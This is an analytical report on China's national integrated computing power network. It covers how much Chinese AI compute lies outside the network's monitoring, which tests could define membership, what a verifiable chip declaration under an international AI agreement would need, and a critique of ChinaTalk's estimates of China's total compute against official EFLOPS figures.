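# Chinese AI compute outside the national computing network

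## China's national computing network and why its coverage matters

China is linking data centres across the country into one state-coordinated system, officially called the "national integrated computing power network" (the national computing network for short). It has eight regions with planned data centre sites, fast data links between them, and software platforms that send computing jobs wherever there is spare capacity. The government wants it to supply computing for artificial intelligence roughly as a grid supplies electricity. But much of the computing that Chinese AI developers use may be outside the network. The amount outside matters to anyone drafting an international agreement on AI, because the agreement would probably start from each state's own account of its computing.

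### AI chips, clusters and limits on compute

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and nearly all of that work is simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. No single chip is enough for the largest models, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, a set of AI chips at one site that can work together on one job. The chips exchange results throughout training, so a slow link delays all of them. People in the field call the whole resource "compute".

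Proposals to limit AI development often become proposals to limit compute, mostly because compute depends on physical hardware. Anyone can copy algorithms and data onto a disk, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and sit in large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling plant, so inspectors can count them. A cap on chips can also be set as a simple number, without the agreed test of ability that a cap on what models can do would need. However, a fixed cap loosens every year as better methods let developers get the same result from fewer operations.

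The United States has acted on similar reasoning since October 2022, when its Commerce Department barred unlicensed sales to China of Nvidia's best chips, then the A100 and H100, and of much of the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower links between chips. New rules in October 2023 barred those versions too, and Nvidia brought out a weaker chip, the H20. The US government halted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in January 2026 began considering licenses for the stronger H200 case by case. The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted chips based on where they went and who bought them, so a Chinese company could still rent one remotely in another country.

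### Two units, H100e and EFLOPS

Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on short, rough numbers) by that of one Nvidia H100, then add up the results for all chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C peaks at about 1.52 thousand trillion of these operations per second and the H100 at about 1.98 thousand trillion, a ratio of 0.77, so 100,000 Ascend 910C chips are about 77,000 H100e. The ratio compares only peak arithmetic, and weaker memory, links or software can leave a real cluster further behind than it suggests.

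China's official totals come in EFLOPS instead. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS; CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from a think tank under the industry ministry, equated it with about two million ordinary laptops. Totals for AI computing, which Chinese officials call "intelligent computing", usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic. One H100 delivers about 0.99 PFLOPS at that precision, so:

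1 EFLOPS = 1,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.99 PFLOPS per chip ≈ 1,010 H100s, or about 1,000 H100e.

Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit figures does little to distort the comparison, because the H100 and most of its rivals run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the ratio between them stays the same. Sparsity and conversion to 32-bit figures can distort it more. The 0.99 figure excludes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and doubles a chip's advertised speed. If officials built their total from the doubled figures, it would represent half as many chips. CAICT's 2021 paper converted AI computing to 32-bit terms, and China's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS was also a 32-bit figure, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank. That target also covered computing of all kinds, so it is not on the same scale as the 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing that officials reported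 for June 2026.

### From "East Data, West Computing" to one network

The network began as a programme to move data work westward. Most of China's data centres were in the east, close to their users, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of both. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, proposed "East Data, West Computing" in March 2020, according to Hanso, and a pilot opened in the western city of Lanzhou that September.

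The government approved the eight regions, which it calls hubs, in two batches, so sources give different approval dates. The NDRC announced the first four, all in the poorer, energy-rich west, in December 2021 (Data Center Dynamics, *China plans four more data center mega clusters*). The other four followed in February 2022. Accounts that give a single date, such as Wang's *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity* (2022), use 17 February 2022, when the government launched the complete project with its eight hubs and ten planned data centre clusters.

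| Hub | Planned data centre clusters | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | December 2021 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | December 2021 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | December 2021 |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | December 2021 |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | February 2022 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | February 2022 |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | February 2022 |
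| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | February 2022 |

In the Chinese plans, a data centre "cluster" is a development zone with many buildings and many owners. Horinger's investors, in Hanso's list, include Huawei, the three state telecom operators and three large banks. The designation doesn't imply that the machines in a zone could work together on one training run, as the chips in an AI cluster do.

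Construction has been fast. Qingyang had no large server hall when it won approval in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS, and planners expected over 200 by the end of 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Use has lagged behind. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's 2025 finding that only 34 to 41 per cent of racks at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei were in use. Some western sites mostly stored data, and Chinese analysts began calling the programme "East Data, West Storage".

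Idle machines are a large part of the case for the second stage, connecting the sites. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) includes a "nationwide integrated computing network" (Euclera's English translation), a platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power, and common standards for pooling and connecting it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China links these measures to US export controls, arguing that if good chips are hard to get, the state can at least send work to data centres with spare capacity. The Five-Year Plan also tightens central control over where local governments build data centres.

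In April 2026 a top-level decision made the network one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes the layout as "8+10+3", meaning the eight hubs, the ten data centre clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply. More than 70 data corridors link hubs with other key regions. A national service platform is connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, and has over 200 providers selling computing to more than 10,000 business users.

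The network is only partly like a power grid. It carries data and tasks to places where suitable chips are free, rather than moving computing power itself, as People's Daily explains. Computing for remote surgery has to run nearby because it needs to return an answer within milliseconds, but training a large model can be queued and run a thousand kilometres away.

### Who runs it and who pays

Three bodies matter most to the network. The NDRC plans it and, with three other departments, approved the hubs. The National Data Administration, which opened in 2023, does much of the coordination and is building the monitoring and scheduling platform. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecom and computing industry and sets its capacity targets. The ministry's latest plan targets 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development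 plan for information, communications sector* (2026).

The industry ministry and the National Data Administration do overlapping work. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported the ministry's September 2026 announcement that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, but did not give the share of capacity covered. Three months earlier, the National Data Administration was still working to put its own platform into service. A foreign negotiator might therefore not know which agency to ask for the master list.

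"Centrally planned" also needs some care. The state chooses the regions and writes the standards, but companies put up most of the money. An NDRC spokesperson said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role and that the commission would coordinate and give policy guidance, as Zhang (2026), in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, reported. The spending figures in circulation reflect this mixture, and they measure different things:

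- **2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years.** Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported this as a draft plan in which state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, adds that the draft sets 2028 as the date for a single connected grid and reserves at least 80 per cent of the core technology for domestic suppliers. The sum itself was not new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces it to January 2025, when officials presented guidelines for national data infrastructure.
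- **4 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030.** This is the NDRC's forecast of new direct investment in computing networks, mainly by companies, in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).
- **3.8 trillion yuan by 2030.** This is the industry ministry's figure for information infrastructure in general, the sector plan that also contains its targets for 5G.

None of these is a state budget, and regional plans are even less firm. Inner Mongolia alone plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, and projects in operation make up 7.46 per cent of that, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

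### Why the network looks like a place to start

Agreements that would need figures of this kind are under discussion. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, to which China belongs, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including disclosure of risks and independent checks. Neither proposal is a treaty on chips, but it is hard to check whether several states are keeping to an agreed pace without some idea of what computing power each has for training.

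A declaration is a state's formal statement, under an agreement, of the AI compute it has. It might list nearly every chip or only the largest sites. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent from arms control. States that accept them declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether the declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is harder to check. In the 1980s Iraq let inspectors verify its declared material while it ran a secret enrichment programme, and they uncovered the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

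China could presumably use its national computing network to declare much of its AI compute without starting a census from scratch. The government has already mapped the network's sites, state telecom companies run many of them, and a common unit of measurement exists. A test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, also collects real-time data on capacity and workload from the ten data centre clusters and some places outside the hubs. By June 2026, the platform covered about 72 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, according to People's Daily.

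A scheduler needs to know how much capacity is free and where, but an inspector needs to know how many chips of each type are in a given hall, who controls them, and whether there are other, undeclared halls. The 72 per cent is also a share of an official total that presumably counts only capacity inside China. The figure that matters for an agreement is coverage, the share of all AI compute used by Chinese developers, wherever it is located, that a declaration would include. If coverage were low, China could keep every promise about its declared sites while the largest training runs took place elsewhere.

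Chinese AI compute could sit outside the national network in several places. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei have their own clusters. Some are in the hub regions, but that alone does not put them under the network's scheduling or monitoring. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu own or rent machines that may not appear on a state platform, and some state research clusters and local computing centres may not appear either. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which no domestic register covers. Smugglers have brought other chips into China in breach of US export controls, and the holders have good reason not to report them. The armed forces and defence universities also have compute that Beijing may not want on any list that foreigners will read.

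## What counts as belonging to the network

Chinese officials describe the national computing network by its hubs, data links and platforms, which leaves open whether a given hall of chips is part of it. A private company's servers in Inner Mongolia are network compute on a map and private property in the company's accounts. Any estimate of what lies outside the network therefore needs a rule for what lies inside, and at least five are plausible:

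- *Location.* The chips are inside one of the eight hub regions or, on a stricter version, inside one of the ten planned data centre clusters.
- *Ownership.* The state, or a company that the state controls, has legal title to the chips. Who owns the building makes no difference.
- *Connection.* The site sends data to a national monitoring platform or takes jobs from a national scheduling platform, either directly or through a city or provincial platform.
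- *Sales.* The operator offers time on the chips to outside customers through such a platform.
- *Approval.* The owner could not have built the site without a permission that the programme itself requires, on top of the ordinary permits for land, construction and power.

A China Mobile hall in Qingyang that rents out its chips through a national platform would pass most, perhaps all, of these tests. Many other sites pass only some of them.

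### Where the tests are loose

A test based on location could use either a hub or the planned cluster inside it, and these differ a lot in size. The Inner Mongolia hub is a whole province-level region, while Horinger, its planned cluster, is a development zone. Local governments also use the word "hub" for places outside the eight national hubs. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, ranks as a "provincial" core hub, although Jiangxi has no national one (张 and 徐, 2026). A hub's computing can also come from far away. *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2026), the Chongqing city government's plan for its hub, supports companies that build clusters of 10,000 cards (circuit boards that each carry one or more AI chips) in Xinjiang, outside every national hub, to serve Chongqing. The plan also sets a target of 100,000 PFLOPS of "schedulable" AI compute by 2027, which may include some of the Xinjiang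 chips.

There can be several companies between a state-owned computing centre and any ministry. A city investment company may own thousands of chips without anyone in the central government having a current count. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study from the think tank CAICT (中国信息通信研究院), groups centres led by local governments with those led by state-owned investment platforms, and singles them out for delivering less value than they could.

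The sales test depends on what operators choose to list. The industry ministry's platform has an online "computing supermarket" with more than 2,000 products (林, 2026, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*), but an operator can list part of a site and leave the rest unlisted. *算力互联互通行动计划*, the government's action plan for connecting computing resources, aims to link the "public" compute of China's leading computing companies by 2026 and nearly all public compute by 2028. Since the plan refers to companies' public compute, "public" presumably means open to outside users, whoever owns it. If so, chips that a company reserves for training its own models would remain outside the network even if the government met both goals.

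Approval under the programme has mostly applied to regions rather than to individual data centres. A newer kind of approval applies to software platforms called "interconnection nodes". By September 2026 the authorities had approved 17 regional nodes, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the building plan for these nodes, describes a set of systems that register computing resources, give them identifying codes, trade them, send tasks to them and monitor them. The chips that later connect to an approved node may need no permission from the programme.

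### What officials mean by "joined"

Officials have published national figures for two of the tests, location and connection. On 29 August 2026 an official of the National Data Administration put China's AI compute at 2.45 million PFLOPS (16-bit) at the end of July. The eight hubs and the three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply had more than 85 per cent of it. Of the national total, 1.45 million PFLOPS was within the "monitoring scope" of the national monitoring and scheduling platform, as 刘 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, reported. That gives:

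1.45 million ÷ 2.45 million ≈ 59 per cent.

The official's wording means that the platform receives data about 59 per cent of China's AI compute, not that this capacity has "joined" the network. A month earlier, *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台* (王, 2026) had reported 1.4 million of 2.4 million PFLOPS as "connected" to the test platform, which seems to be the same measure under a looser name. In official news, "joined" refers to organisations. More than 20 bodies that schedule computing joined the test platform in late August, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). One was the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed marketplace with a core node in Zhengzhou, outside every hub. It had gathered some 250,000 GPU cards, according to 钛媒体's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026), but when a marketplace joins, the national platform doesn't gain control of every card on it.

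In Ningxia, the hub region that contains the Zhongwei cluster, monitoring is further along than scheduling. Its regional platform joined the national one on about 1 September. 东方财富网's *宁夏算力监测调度平台接入全国一体化算力网* (2026) reported that the monitoring module could by then send data to the national platform in real time, while engineers were still testing the link for scheduling. (The same report puts the monitored share at over 60 per cent, slightly more than the official figures give.) Two weeks later, in the first trial of moving work between Ningxia and the coastal province of Fujian, operators shifted some tasks from pilot racks in the cities of Fuzhou and Xiamen to Zhongwei, according to 赵 (2026), in *算力与绿电共舞*. In June, a China Mobile product manager had told People's Daily that it was not yet settled whether the network needs a single scheduling authority.

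The monitored share has also been falling. The 72 per cent monitored in June was 1.37 million PFLOPS, which implies a national total of about 1.9 million. By the August announcement, the monitored amount had grown by 6 per cent and the total by 29 per cent. Some of that gap may exist because officials update the two numbers at different times. But the total had been only 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), so companies are probably installing chips faster than the platform is connecting them.

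The August figures also show that a site's location doesn't establish whether it is connected to the platform. The hubs and the three zones had at least 0.85 × 2.45 million ≈ 2.08 million PFLOPS. Even if every monitored chip were in those areas, 0.63 million PFLOPS there, about 30 per cent, would be unmonitored. The platform may still cover all ten planned clusters, since the hub regions contain many data centres outside the clusters.

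All these figures concern the National Data Administration's test platform. The industry ministry's platform had connected to ten provincial-level regions by August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*) and to all 31 a year later. Unified scheduling was still among its next steps in September, according to 林. Connecting to a province's platform adds only the sites that report to that province. A data centre could be visible to one agency but missing from the other's total.

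### Alibaba's Zhangbei site

Zhangbei is a windy county north-west of Beijing where Alibaba runs a large AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes the site as part of "East Data, West Computing" and lists Alibaba as the owner and likely user of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group, works from satellite images. Analysts identify the cooling equipment on the roofs, model how much power the computers below can use, and convert the power into computing capacity. They get 169 megawatts and 6.31 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per second, and estimate that the chips are Nvidia H20s. Dividing by the peak speed of each chip gives the size of the site:

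6.31 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 2.96 × 10¹⁴ per H20 ≈ 213,000 H20s

6.31 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per H100 ≈ 32,000 H100e

Both numbers depend on the guess about the chip, because nobody can read a model number from orbit.

Alibaba's site in Zhangbei county meets the location test because the county belongs to Zhangjiakou, where the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub has its planned cluster. But Alibaba opened a large facility in the county in 2016, according to *Mapping China's inland data centers* by sinocities, four years before the NDRC proposed the programme. Cheap wind and solar power drew both the company and the planners there.

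Zhangbei fails the ownership test because its owner, Alibaba, is a private company. It is harder to establish whether the site is connected to the network. The test platform covers the Zhangjiakou cluster, so it is fairly likely that some data from the site reaches the platform. But nearly a third or more of the capacity in the hubs and zones is unmonitored, and Epoch AI doesn't mention any link in its account. The site has about 31,600 PFLOPS in official units, or 1.3 per cent of the national total, which is too little to identify in the published totals.

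It is also unknown whether the site passes the sales test. Alibaba has a large cloud business and could rent out part of Zhangbei without using a state platform. Sales through its own website would not count.

The government approved the surrounding hub in February 2022, and the construction that Epoch AI tracks began in May 2024. The last three buildings came into use in about January 2026, after what Epoch AI calls an upgrade with new chillers, so parts of the site may be older than the chips inside. None of this shows that Alibaba needed the programme's permission for this site. Epoch AI's label correctly describes where the site is, but it does not establish that the state can see or direct the chips. The same question applies to Huawei's site at Horinger and VNET's at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia.

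### A leased hall and a city-owned centre

Two invented cases separate the tests more cleanly, because their details can be fixed in advance.

In the first case, a private AI developer leases a hall from China Telecom in Huailai, another county of Zhangjiakou. This is realistic because China Telecom has a campus there and sinocities lists private operators alongside the state telecom companies. China Telecom supplies space, power and cooling. The developer brings its own chips, uses all of them to train its own models and reports nothing to any platform. In the second case, a city in a province with no hub builds a computing centre through a company it owns. The centre rents out its chips through the city's platform, which passes its data and listings to a national one.

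| Test | Alibaba Zhangbei | Leased hall in a hub | City-owned centre outside every hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ownership | No | No | Yes |
| Connection | Not known | No | Yes |
| Sales | Not known | No | Yes |
| Approval | Region approved; site not known | Region approved; chips need none | No |

The leased hall belongs to the network only in that it is located in a hub, while the city-owned centre is outside the hubs but belongs in other respects. A declaration that listed compute by hub address would include the developer's chips, about which the state has no data, and omit the city's chips, for which it has daily records.

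Small changes to the first case, or to the tests, could make some or all of the hall count as part of the network. If China Telecom reported its campus to the national platform, the hall would be connected in a weak sense, since China Telecom would know how much power its tenant used but not necessarily which chips used it. If the developer rented out spare chips at night through a state marketplace, those chips would pass the sales test, but the rest of the hall would remain unlisted. A loose ownership test based on the landlord would count the whole hall as state compute, although China Telecom couldn't lawfully use any of the chips.

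### Monitoring a site, scheduling its work and knowing its chips

Monitoring a site means receiving reports on its capacity, how much of it is free and how busy the site is. A scheduler can also place jobs there, which requires software access and an agreement with the operator. Neither monitoring nor scheduling requires knowing which individual chips are in the building. A job that needs 1,000 chips of a certain model can run on any 1,000 of them, and the operator can replace a broken chip without affecting the service.

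An inspector cares which individual chips are in a hall. Makers give each chip or board a serial number. With a list of those numbers, an inspector can check the chips in a hall against the makers' sales records, or catch an operator who shows the same chips at two sites in the same month. The inspector can also tell if a chip has left the hall since the last visit, even if another of the same model has replaced it.

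Total card counts and computing power are not enough to identify the chips in a cluster. According to 赵, the Zhongwei cluster had 186,000 cards and 130,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025, or about 0.70 PFLOPS per card. If that is a 16-bit figure, the cards could all be one mid-range chip, or they could be a mixture of two H100s for every H20, which averages 0.71. The mixture would be far more useful for training a large model, because the developer could put the H100s together in a single cluster.

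Some Chinese platforms collect much more than totals. In November 2025 Xiamen, a port city outside the hubs, wrote a reporting format for the computing centres that connect to its scheduling platform. Under the format (厦门市算力调度服务平台, 2025), each centre sends a daily record of every card, listing its ID, server, brand, model and speed. Centres also report the name and official registration code of every company that rents from them, and how that company's use divides between Chinese and Nvidia chips. For each customer, they send 24 hourly readings of how heavily the chips, memory and network links are being used. Records like these could help an inspector notice a long training run, which would keep thousands of chips and the links between them busy for weeks.

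These records would be less useful for proving what hardware is there. The five card fields do not include the maker's serial number, and a centre could meet the requirement with an ID that its own software generates. The number of cards can differ from the number of chips, because the Atlas 300I Duo, one of the Huawei products in the format's examples, has two processors on each card. The format also requires encryption and digital signatures, which show who sent a record and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the operator told the truth.

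The format is designed for matching customers with free capacity. One of its measures of "use" is the share of capacity that customers have rented, so a centre that has rented out 50 of its 100 PFLOPS reports 50 per cent, even if the renters leave the chips idle. *东数西算”枢纽节点智算规模占比超八成* (王, 2025) reports that Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, described a similar aim for the national platform in 2025.

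### The test a declaration would need

Connection is the relevant test for a declaration, because only connection guarantees that the state is receiving data about a site. Officials can't tell what a data hall contains from its hub address or regional approval. The state could get records from sites it owns, but someone would still have to collect them, and a test based on state ownership would exclude Alibaba and most other large AI companies. Sales listings cover only the capacity an operator wants to rent out.

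But the connection would have to be stricter than the one officials now report. The site would need to report every AI chip it holds, including those it never rents out, and list each chip's model, maker's serial number, address, legal owner and the company that controls it. Xiamen's format already covers the model, and adding a serial number to a daily record is a small software change. Getting private companies to send such records for their own training clusters would be much harder, since rivals and foreign governments would like to see them. Customer names and hourly readings could stay in China if the agreement limited only the number of chips, but a limit on training runs would probably require sharing some of them abroad.

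The duty to declare chips should not depend on any of the five tests. If an agreement covered only chips that belonged to the network, an owner could avoid declaring them by disconnecting a site or building just outside a cluster. Companies already build outside the clusters for ordinary commercial reasons. Chindata, a data centre company that earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, has a very large facility near Datong in Shanxi province, which is outside the ten clusters, according to sinocities. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem by applying the duty to the material itself. The standard agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere else. An equally broad rule for AI chips would cover both leased halls and city-owned centres, and could extend to chips that a Chinese company controls abroad.

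With the duty set that way, the network affects how much of the list China could fill in from records it already has. The National Data Administration's platform monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS in August 2026, so it could cover at most that much. It could probably list less than that chip by chip, if other local platforms are like Xiamen's and collect no serial numbers.

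## How much AI compute China has in total

The 1.45 million PFLOPS on the national monitoring platform was 59 per cent of an official total, but that total presumably leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, and it may miss some at home. Nobody publishes a complete figure. Outsiders can estimate one by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained, or by adding up the work those chips do and calculating how many it would take. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tried both. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, Nick Corvino counted work, and each arrived at about 2.8 million H100e before they compared results.

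### Counting the chips

For each model of chip, Zakaria estimated how many had reached Chinese users and converted the number to H100e. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, he sorts the results into four groups, each with a range that he thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure:

| Group | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
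| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable of these, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Before the October 2022 controls, Chinese customers bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100e. Over the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, which together add 155,000 H100e. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add just 224,000 H100e because an H20 has only 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed. AMD's chips make up the remaining 22,000 H100e.

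The H20 has a lot of fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model to answer users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise legal imports from 0.46 million to 1.73 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the better guide to how large a model China could train, but it badly understates how many users China could serve.

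Huawei supplies 78 per cent of the compute from domestic chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs (499,000 H100e). Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 slower chips (70,500 H100e). Zakaria left out the smallest makers, and for several others his shipment figures stop in mid-2025. He is fairly comfortable with the unit counts but doubts that the chips reach their advertised speeds.

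The estimates for the other two groups are much less certain. For smuggling, Zakaria added a think tank's median estimate for 2024 to his own simulation of 2025. For remote access, he simulated the size of known overseas projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. Remote access is the largest group, and he trusts its estimate least.

The overall range is wider than it needs to be. The low ends of the four ranges add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, so the overall range seems to be a simple sum. The true figure would be at either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the four errors are unrelated, combining them in the usual way (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. This range is still wide, and it depends on inputs to the two simulations that Zakaria had to guess. He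 also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

### Counting the work

Corvino's ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, first estimates the compute needed for inference, which totals 237,000 H100e. The largest category is businesses that connect their software to a model, which Corvino puts at 50,000 H100e running day and night. Recommendation systems such as Douyin's video feed need perhaps 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses need another 45,000. About 300 million casual chatbot users together need only about 1,000.

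Very little of this comes from Chinese disclosures. For the business category, Corvino took OpenAI's figures on its heaviest corporate customers, scaled them up to guess total American business use, and assumed China's business use was 40 per cent of that. Chips that serve users sit idle at night and between requests, so Corvino assumed they are busy 55 per cent of the time.

For training, the anchor is DeepSeek's published figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model. Corvino raised it by half, suspecting that Chinese labs understate their compute, and then estimated how many runs of various sizes all Chinese developers carry out. The result was 298 million H100e-hours a year, the equivalent of about 71 V3 runs at the raised figure. A training chip, on Corvino's assumptions, works for four months of the year at 80 per cent, or 2,336 hours. So:

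237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

These add up to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as a floor, the fewest chips that could do the observed work. China has surely bought more than that, since some chips are in transit, waiting for a building or held in reserve. The last step is to divide the floor by the share of the whole fleet in use, which Corvino puts at somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent:

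- At 10 per cent, the total is 5.6 million H100e.
- At 20 per cent, it is 2.8 million.
- At 30 per cent, it is 1.9 million.

Near the middle of that range, one percentage point moves the answer by about 140,000 H100e, more than the entire training pool.

### Why the match proves little

Corvino's range would have fit any count between 1.9 and 5.6 million chips. The two central figures match because Corvino chose the midpoint, 20 per cent, based on conversations and commonly proposed values. At 15 per cent, an equally defensible choice, the total would have been 3.7 million. Corvino acknowledges the guesswork and accepts that both counts could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

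There also seems to be a mistake in the last step. Corvino defines the 20 per cent as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment, and includes training chips between runs among the idle ones. But the floor of 558,000 already includes idle chips. The division by 55 per cent added the idle inference chips, and the four-month working year added the idle training chips. To match the definition, the calculation should start from chips actually running, which are the 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, 34,000 for training:

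(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.36 million H100e

With 10 and 30 per cent, the corrected range is 0.9 to 2.7 million, which no longer matches the chip count. The original 2.8 million would be right only if four in five Chinese chips were out of service, in addition to those idling in working clusters. The official rate of rack use, 71.4 per cent in June 2026, doesn't show whether this is the case, because a rack can be in use while its chips are idle.

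The two totals may cover different chips. Corvino counts chips that China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips rented through remote access. Companies have little reason to keep renting chips that are idle most of the time, so a fleet-wide utilisation rate of 20 per cent would be a poor fit for the rented chips. Zakaria's figure for chips inside China, about 1.8 million H100e, would be the fairer comparison with Corvino's total.

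If the floor from Corvino's count is even roughly right, China's observed AI services and training runs need well under a million H100e, and any chip shortage would have to result from the quality of the chips or from who holds them.

### The official totals

The industry ministry reports China's AI computing capacity several times a year, usually through an official at a press conference or trade event. At about 1,010 H100s per EFLOPS, and assuming that every figure from 2025 onwards refers to 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the series looks like this:

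| End of | EFLOPS | Added since previous figure | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | n/a | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 266 | 1.06 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.62 million |

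The March 2025 figure comes from the Digital China Summit (2025) website, which attributes it to the ministry. Vice minister Xiong Jijun announced the June 2025 figure at a computing conference in Datong that August, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Another vice minister, Zhang Yunming, gave the totals for December, reported by China Daily (2026), and for March 2026, reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the June 2026 total and the figure for rack use. The newest total comes from a press conference on 20 October, where the ministry's Xie Cun said that capacity had grown by 146 per cent in a year, as 周 and 赵 (2026) reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. That growth rate implies the total for September 2025. The ministry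 was still using the figure of 2,592 EFLOPS in late November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

The National Data Administration publishes its own totals. In mid-2025 its head gave a total of 780,000 PFLOPS (China Daily (2025)), close to the ministry's, and at the end of that year the two totals were identical. The administration's total for July 2026, which Xinhua reported in August, was 2.45 million PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. This is about 6 per cent above the July value estimated by linear interpolation between the ministry's June and September figures. The ministry's announcements don't give the numerical precision of its figures.

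The ministry's series also helps to explain why the share of compute that the national platform monitors appeared to fall from 72 to 59 per cent. The 72 per cent reported in June 2026 implied a national total of about 1.9 million PFLOPS, which matches the ministry's figure for March. Against the total for the end of June, the same 1.37 million monitored PFLOPS would have been 63 per cent. Most of the apparent drop therefore probably happened because officials had used an old total to calculate the 72 per cent.

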